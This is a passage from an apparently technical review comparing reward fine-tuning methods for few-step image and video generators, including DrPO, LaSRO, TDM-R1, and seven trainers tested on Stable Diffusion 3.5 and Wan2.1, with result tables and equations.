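This is 0.96 for six pictures and 2.22 for 24. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 is 1.95 above it. A single round therefore stays fairly close to the original model but gains little, and quadrupling the number of pictures raises the gain by only about half. Larger gains need repeated rounds, each starting from the previous round's generator.

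The loss for training on the kept pictures matters too. The ordinary denoising loss would blur a few-step generator's output, because every kept picture has a positive weight. Jia and colleagues' filter-and-distil baseline used the consistency distillation loss, which keeps the output sharp but may pass on little of the reward. In consistency distillation with a frozen teacher, the pictures only supply the noisy inputs, and the targets come from the teacher's paths. A student that already reproduced the teacher perfectly would therefore learn nothing from better pictures. This may partly explain why the baseline raised ImageReward only about a quarter as much as LaSRO did. The filter also discards five of every six scored pictures, so the generator never learns what to avoid.

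### Training the slow model first

A developer can also fine-tune the slow model, where policy gradients work with any reward, and then distil it into a fast one. Microsoft's *Lens* describes pre-training, then reinforcement learning to remove flaws and improve composition, then distillation into the 4-step Lens-Turbo. The team found that the prompts for reinforcement learning must cover the range of the original training data, or the model gets worse on some kinds of input.

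Generating pictures with the slow model may require relatively little compute. The pictures for Lens's reinforcement learning would take about 180 hours on one H100 at the model's normal speed, or about 50 hours with the 4-step version. Both figures are very small compared with the 192,000 A100 hours used for pre-training. For a developer who already plans to distil the model, training the slow model first adds little compute.

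Adapting a finished fast model to several rewards requires a new distillation for each reward, and each distillation takes thousands of processor-hours for a model like SDXL.

Distillation can also lose part of the gain. In the TDM-R1 ablation, a student distilled from a reward-tuned teacher soon stopped improving. One possible cause is a loss that does not depend on the teacher. For example, an adversarial loss that uses ordinary photographs as its real examples pushes the student towards photographs and away from high-reward pictures. Using the tuned teacher's own pictures as the real examples would avoid this conflict.

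### Drifting Preference Optimization

*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) introduces DrPO, which fine-tunes the distilled generator without probabilities, reward gradients or intermediate steps. DrPO uses the reward only to rank pictures, then moves each picture towards nearby winners and away from nearby losers. It measures distance in the feature space of a frozen network $\phi$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The default $\phi$ is an encoder with 340 million parameters that works directly on latents.

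One update for one prompt proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 24 samples of starting noise. Make a picture from each with the current generator, and another from the same noise with the frozen original.
2. Compute the features of all 48 pictures. Call those of the current pictures $z_1, \dots, z_{24}$.
3. Score the 24 current pictures with the target reward and draw 12 pairs from them. Put the features of the better picture in each pair into a set of winners $W$ and those of the worse one into a set of losers $L$.
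4. Compute a direction $V(z_i)$ for each current picture from the winners, the losers and the original model's pictures.
5. Set the target $z_i^* = z_i + \eta V(z_i)$, treat it as a constant, and update the generator to reduce the average of $\tfrac12\|z_i - z_i^*\|^2$.

The gradient of this loss is $-\eta\,(\partial z_i/\partial\theta)^\top V(z_i)$, averaged over the pictures. The direction $V$ therefore takes the place of a reward gradient in feature space. With the default encoder, backpropagation runs through $\phi$ and the generator but not through the decoder or the reward model.

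To compute $V$, define the local average of a set $S$ around a point $z$ as

$$\mu_S(z) = \frac{\sum_{a \in S} k(z,a)\, a}{\sum_{a \in S} k(z,a)}, \qquad k(z,a) = e^{-\|z-a\|^2/2\rho^2},$$

so that members of $S$ within a distance of about $\rho$ count most. With $R$ for the features of the original model's pictures and $Z$ for those of the current ones, the direction is

$$V(z) = \big[\mu_W(z) - \mu_L(z)\big] + \lambda\big[\mu_R(z) - \mu_Z(z)\big].$$

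The left bracket points from the local average of the losers to the local average of the winners. The right bracket pulls the generator back towards the original model wherever their pictures differ.

The preference direction is the gradient of a simple reward estimate. A picture that beats 80% of the others wins four out of five random pairings, so pictures like it appear four times as often among the winners as among the losers. DrPO estimates this ratio from the sums of $k(z,a)$ over each set and takes its logarithm:

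$$E(z) = \gamma\Big[\log \sum_{a \in W} k(z,a) - \log \sum_{a \in L} k(z,a)\Big].$$

The gradient of the winners' part is $\gamma(\mu_W(z) - z)/\rho^2$, and the losers' part has the same form. Subtracting them cancels $z$ and leaves the difference between the two local averages, multiplied by $\gamma/\rho^2$. Jiang and colleagues describe the estimate as a reward proxy. DrPO thus avoids a trained surrogate network but still follows the gradient of a proxy. It builds a new proxy for each prompt from 24 scores, whereas LaSRO's surrogate can carry what it learns from one prompt to the next.

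The working version scales the directions for several values of $\rho$ to the same average size and then adds them. A coarse reward can give all 24 pictures the same score, and because the definition of a pair allows ties, the winners and losers are then arbitrary. Unless the trainer drops such groups, the scaling turns a meaningless difference into a full-size update.

### DrPO's results

The main experiments trained one-step versions of SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo on PickScore. Each update used 768 images (24 for each of 32 prompts) and changed only LoRA matrices. The table shows SDXL-Turbo's results on 424 test prompts. The aesthetic score and ImageReward were held out of training.

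| Training of one-step SDXL-Turbo | Uses reward gradient | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.45 | 6.06 | 0.94 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 24.45 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| VGG-Flow, adapted to one step | Yes | 24.27 | 6.49 | 1.22 |
| DPO, adapted to one step | No | 22.77 | 6.23 | 1.04 |
| PSO | No | 22.56 | 6.09 | 0.90 |
| GRPO, adapted to one step | No | 22.50 | 6.08 | 0.96 |
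| DrPO | No | 23.66 | 6.72 | 1.25 |

DrPO achieves 60% of DRaFT's gain on the training reward, PickScore, but 93% of its gain on ImageReward. On SD-Turbo, the figures are 57% and 98%. Much of DRaFT's extra gain on PickScore therefore does not carry over to ImageReward. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model instructed to penalise malformed objects and ignore superficial polish, also ranked DrPO's images above DRaFT's. The comparison did not include human ratings.

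DrPO's lead over the other methods without a reward gradient is less informative, because those methods were at a disadvantage. The DPO baseline learned from fixed pairs of images, while DrPO ranks new ones at every update. PSO has no training signal of its own in one-step generation. The GRPO baseline changes each finished latent slightly and treats the change as a random action, but it reuses the starting noise as that change. The starting noise therefore fully determines the action, and the update does not estimate how the reward responds to a change in the image. The baseline's failure is little evidence of how a policy gradient with independent noise would perform.

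Changing the target reward shows how well the gains carry over. The table gives results for SD-Turbo.

| Target reward | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.05 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 6.39 | 1.01 |
| ImageReward | 21.54 | 23.98 | 6.31 | 1.63 |
| HPS | 21.13 | 27.82 | 5.40 | 0.56 |
| CLIP score | 21.04 | 28.62 | 5.49 | 0.33 |
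| CLIP score and PickScore | 23.01 | 28.60 | 6.33 | 1.01 |

Training on ImageReward lowered PickScore and made images match the prompt less well, and training on HPS or the CLIP score lowered the aesthetic score. Using only ranks does not prevent over-optimisation. Training on the CLIP score and PickScore together worked much better, keeping nearly all of the CLIP gain and about three-quarters of the PickScore gain. In a separate test, adding the pull towards the original model made little difference, changing PickScore from 23.55 to 23.49 and the CLIP score from 25.88 to 26.22.

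The team used GenEval as the reward without a gradient and trained SD-Turbo separately on each type of task. Counting rose from 33.8% to 42.5%, pairs of objects from 46.5% to 55.6%, and position from 8% to 13%. These gains are small next to TDM-R1's, although TDM-R1 had a stronger base model and four steps. A shortage of successes can't fully explain the small gains, because even at a success rate of 8%, about 86% of groups of 24 contain at least one correct picture. Jiang and colleagues warn that the direction will be poor if the features do not represent the property the reward measures, and features that recognise objects may encode their positions less clearly.

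The ablations confirm that the choice of features matters more than the other choices. Using raw latents as features made the pictures much worse, with an aesthetic score of 4.54. Changing the kernel $k$ moved PickScore by at most 0.13, and 32 candidates per prompt did hardly better than 24 (23.57 against 23.53). On SDXL-Turbo, the best features came from the frozen original generator, which raised PickScore by 0.66 after 100 updates, compared with 0.48 for an image encoder. In LaSRO's ablations, a diffusion backbone also worked better.

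DrPO's clearest advantage is speed with large reward models. With HPSv3 as the reward model and equal batch sizes, one update took 6.2 seconds with DrPO and 21.6 seconds with DRaFT, which had to backpropagate through HPSv3's seven billion parameters.

### Seven trainers on one generator

DrPO's comparison covers only one-step generation and includes weak baselines. Lin and colleagues tested a different set of methods at four steps, with shared code for generating, scoring and evaluating pictures. Their starting model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium distilled into a four-step average-velocity model that generates 512 by 512 pixel pictures. Each training iteration used 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts.

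Five of the trainers use only group advantages. FewStepGRPO adapts Flow-GRPO, MeanFlowAWM and DMDAWM adapt advantage-weighted matching, and MeanFlowNFT and DMDNFT adapt DiffusionNFT. All five need the velocity at a point. FewStepGRPO, MeanFlowAWM and MeanFlowNFT recover it from the average velocity, while DMDAWM and DMDNFT take it from an auxiliary network.

The remaining two trainers use the reward gradient. ReFL moves a clean prediction one step up the gradient and trains the network towards the result. FewStepOPSD takes two steps up and two steps down, then trains the network towards the upper point and away from the lower one. The group advantage sets the balance between these two objectives, but in practice the balance barely changed, so the method behaved much like ReFL.

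### A text-recognition reward

The first test rewarded correctly rendered text, as judged by a text-recognition program. This reward has no gradient, so only the five group-advantage trainers could use it. The generator's accuracy before training was 0.498.

| Trainer | After 50 iterations | After 100 | After 150 | After 200 | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewStepGRPO | 0.599 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.776 | 451 |
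| MeanFlowAWM | 0.575 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 496 |
| DMDAWM | 0.698 | 0.820 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 342 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 0.785 | 0.850 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 483 |
| DMDNFT | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.897 | 346 |

MeanFlowNFT learned fastest per iteration. DMDAWM came close by iteration 200, but its held-out quality had collapsed by then, with HPSv3 falling from 12.86 to 5.05 and ImageReward from 1.23 to 0.09. MeanFlowNFT's published scores are 10.64 and 0.89, but they come from iteration 100, when its text accuracy was only 0.850. The iterations differ because Lin and colleagues evaluated each trainer at its first saved checkpoint with an accuracy above 0.82, which DMDAWM just missed at iteration 100 with 0.820.

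A fairer comparison is between MeanFlowNFT and DMDNFT, since both were measured at iteration 100 and their accuracies are close. DMDNFT had an HPSv3 score of 7.58 and an ImageReward of 0.56, so it lost more quality than MeanFlowNFT, and its accuracy was slightly lower. Even MeanFlowNFT lowered every held-out score, including GenEval2, which fell from 0.363 to 0.306.

The policy gradient did not work with an auxiliary network. In an early run, text accuracy fell from 0.498 to 0.016 within 40 iterations, even though the network's training loss was improving. The network was trained on finished images with noise added, but the policy gradient required velocities at the noisy latents the sampler had passed through.

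### Differentiable rewards

The second test used the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, all of which have gradients. The table shows results after 400 iterations. HPSv3, ImageReward and GenEval2 were held out. Lin and colleagues consider differences of about 0.03 on GenEval2 too small to interpret.

| Trainer | Training reward | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
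| Before training | 1.450 | 10.30 | 1.11 | 0.363 | – |
| FewStepGRPO | 1.461 | 11.58 | 1.19 | 0.379 | 423 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 1.477 | 12.59 | 1.27 | 0.363 | 425 |
| DMDAWM | 1.498 | 13.10 | 1.27 | 0.353 | 304 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 1.509 | 13.23 | 1.39 | 0.407 | 435 |
| DMDNFT | 1.519 | 13.49 | 1.34 | 0.412 | 326 |
| ReFL | 1.623 | 13.24 | 1.47 | 0.452 | 219 |
| FewStepOPSD | 1.641 | 13.06 | 1.48 | 0.463 | 268 |

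The gradient methods raised the training reward far more than the others and also led on ImageReward and GenEval2. They did not lead on HPSv3 because training had gone on too long for that score, which peaked by iteration 100 and then fell while the training reward kept rising. At iteration 200, ReFL still scored 13.80 on HPSv3, higher than any trainer after 400 iterations.

The velocity correction clearly improved the results. Using the average velocity directly in Flow-GRPO's loss gave a training reward of 1.438 and an HPSv3 score of 9.62, compared with 1.461 and 11.58 for the corrected version. Uncorrected DiffusionNFT ended at 1.440 and 11.79, compared with 1.509 and 13.23 for MeanFlowNFT.

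CLIPScore fell from 0.289 to between 0.279 and 0.285 with the five group-advantage trainers, while the gradient methods raised it to 0.317 and 0.322. Lin and colleagues point out that CLIPScore varies little between pictures for the same prompt, so it accounts for only 30% of the variation in the three scores. This can't fully explain the drop, since HPSv2 accounts for just 16% and still improved. HPSv2 and PickScore both predict human preferences, so pictures that score well on one probably tend to score well on the other, and together they outweigh CLIPScore.

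With CLIPScore as the only reward and 72 pictures per prompt, MeanFlowNFT raised CLIPScore to 0.325, slightly above both gradient methods, but HPSv2 and PickScore stopped improving. A group advantage reduces several rewards to one number per picture, so the rewards compete for influence. A gradient contains a separate direction for each reward, and a single update can often follow all of them to some extent. Competing rewards can still improve together, as CLIP score and PickScore did when DrPO combined them.

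Lin and colleagues also ran the finished models with 8, 16 and 32 steps. Some pictures became visibly cleaner at 8 or 16 steps, but the average scores showed no consistent gain. In two selected cases, 32 steps turned the picture into little more than text. The original slow model, run with guidance for 32 steps, had a lower HPSv3 score (9.96) than any fine-tuned model at four steps.

### Training time and the reversal on video

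Generating and scoring the 1,152 pictures took about 78 seconds per iteration for the group-advantage trainers. Most of their time went into updating the weights. The velocity correction requires two extra network calls each time the trainer evaluates the loss, which probably explains most of the time difference between the "MeanFlow" and "DMD" trainers. Sampling took longer for ReFL, 175 seconds, because that stage includes backpropagation through the reward models and the decoder. But ReFL evaluates the loss once per picture instead of four times, and its weight update took only 44 seconds.

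The methods ranked differently on video. The team fine-tuned a four-step version of Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 81-frame clips. The reward combined two forms of HPSv3 with scores for motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt.

| Trainer | Training reward | VBench (held out) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.54 | 83.68 | – |
| FewStepGRPO | 15.89 | 83.62 | 1,633 |
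| MeanFlowAWM | 16.66 | 83.70 | 1,637 |
| DMDAWM | 16.78 | 83.64 | 1,824 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 16.80 | 83.62 | 1,631 |
| DMDNFT | 17.93 | 83.38 | 1,824 |
| ReFL | 16.46 | 83.69 | 2,426 |
| FewStepOPSD | 16.26 | 83.60 | 2,623 |

The gradient methods now used the most compute and ended with a lower reward than they started with, even though they used 1.5 times as many clips. Leaving out the two scores without gradients is unlikely to be the main reason, because they make up only a few per cent of the total. An inaccurate gradient is a more likely cause. To save memory, the team decoded each clip one latent frame at a time, although the decoder normally uses earlier frames as context. In a test on two frames, this turned the gradient by 79 degrees on average, leaving it almost unrelated to the correct direction.

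DMDNFT raised the reward most, but it had the lowest VBench score and produced clips with the least motion. The "DMD" trainers also lost their speed advantage, because training the auxiliary network takes a lot of compute for a video model.

All these results come from single runs with four steps, and the image tests use one base model. A small difference between two trainers could easily reverse in a second run. The large gaps, such as the one between ReFL and FewStepGRPO on images, are more reliable. Lin and colleagues did not include DrPO, LaSRO or TDM-R1.

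### Do few-step generators need a surrogate?

A four-step generator can reach a high non-differentiable reward without a learned surrogate. The closest comparison with TDM-R1 is the GenEval run of RTDMD by Huang and colleagues, which used the same base model, reward and number of generator calls but no learned reward. RTDMD scored slightly higher overall (0.94 against 0.92), while TDM-R1 was better at object positions (0.93 against 0.87), the hardest part of the benchmark. But each team distilled its own generator by a different method, which could easily account for the 0.02 gap in overall score. A fair test would start both methods from the same distilled generator and allow them the same number of scored pictures.

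For text rendering, MeanFlowNFT's peak of 0.945 practically equals TDM-R1's 0.95, again from the same base model with four calls. Training on text raised TDM-R1's ImageReward, whereas MeanFlowNFT's had already fallen clearly by iteration 100. However, the two teams used different test prompts, and TDM-R1 trains with a substantial penalty that pulls it towards its teacher, while MeanFlowNFT gives its penalty a very small weight. The difference in quality may therefore come from the penalty rather than the surrogate.

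A surrogate also does not clearly reduce the number of images that the target reward must score. MeanFlowNFT, which uses no surrogate, passed 0.85 after about 115,000 scored images, while LaSRO needs at least 120,000 to pre-train its surrogate for ImageReward before the generator's first update.

In one-step generation, where a policy gradient has nothing to train, DrPO uses a temporary stand-in built from 24 images instead of a trained surrogate. It raised SDXL-Turbo's ImageReward by 0.31 while training on PickScore. LaSRO raised the same generator's ImageReward by 0.09 while training on ImageReward itself. The two methods cannot be ranked from these figures, because the test prompts differ and LaSRO used a sharply reduced learning rate to prevent over-optimisation, but the figures are evidence against the idea that one-step training requires a trained surrogate.

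The case for a surrogate is strongest at two steps, where LaSRO clearly beat a policy gradient, a preference loss and filter-and-distil training. Those were weaker competitors than DrPO or MeanFlowNFT, neither of which was tested against LaSRO in these comparisons. DrPO should extend to two steps, since it only needs to differentiate from the features back to the weights. A surrogate is also promising for video, because scoring latents would avoid the decoder that spoiled the reward gradient. However, DOLLAR's small surrogate had only a slight advantage there, and DMDNFT raised its video reward using scores alone.
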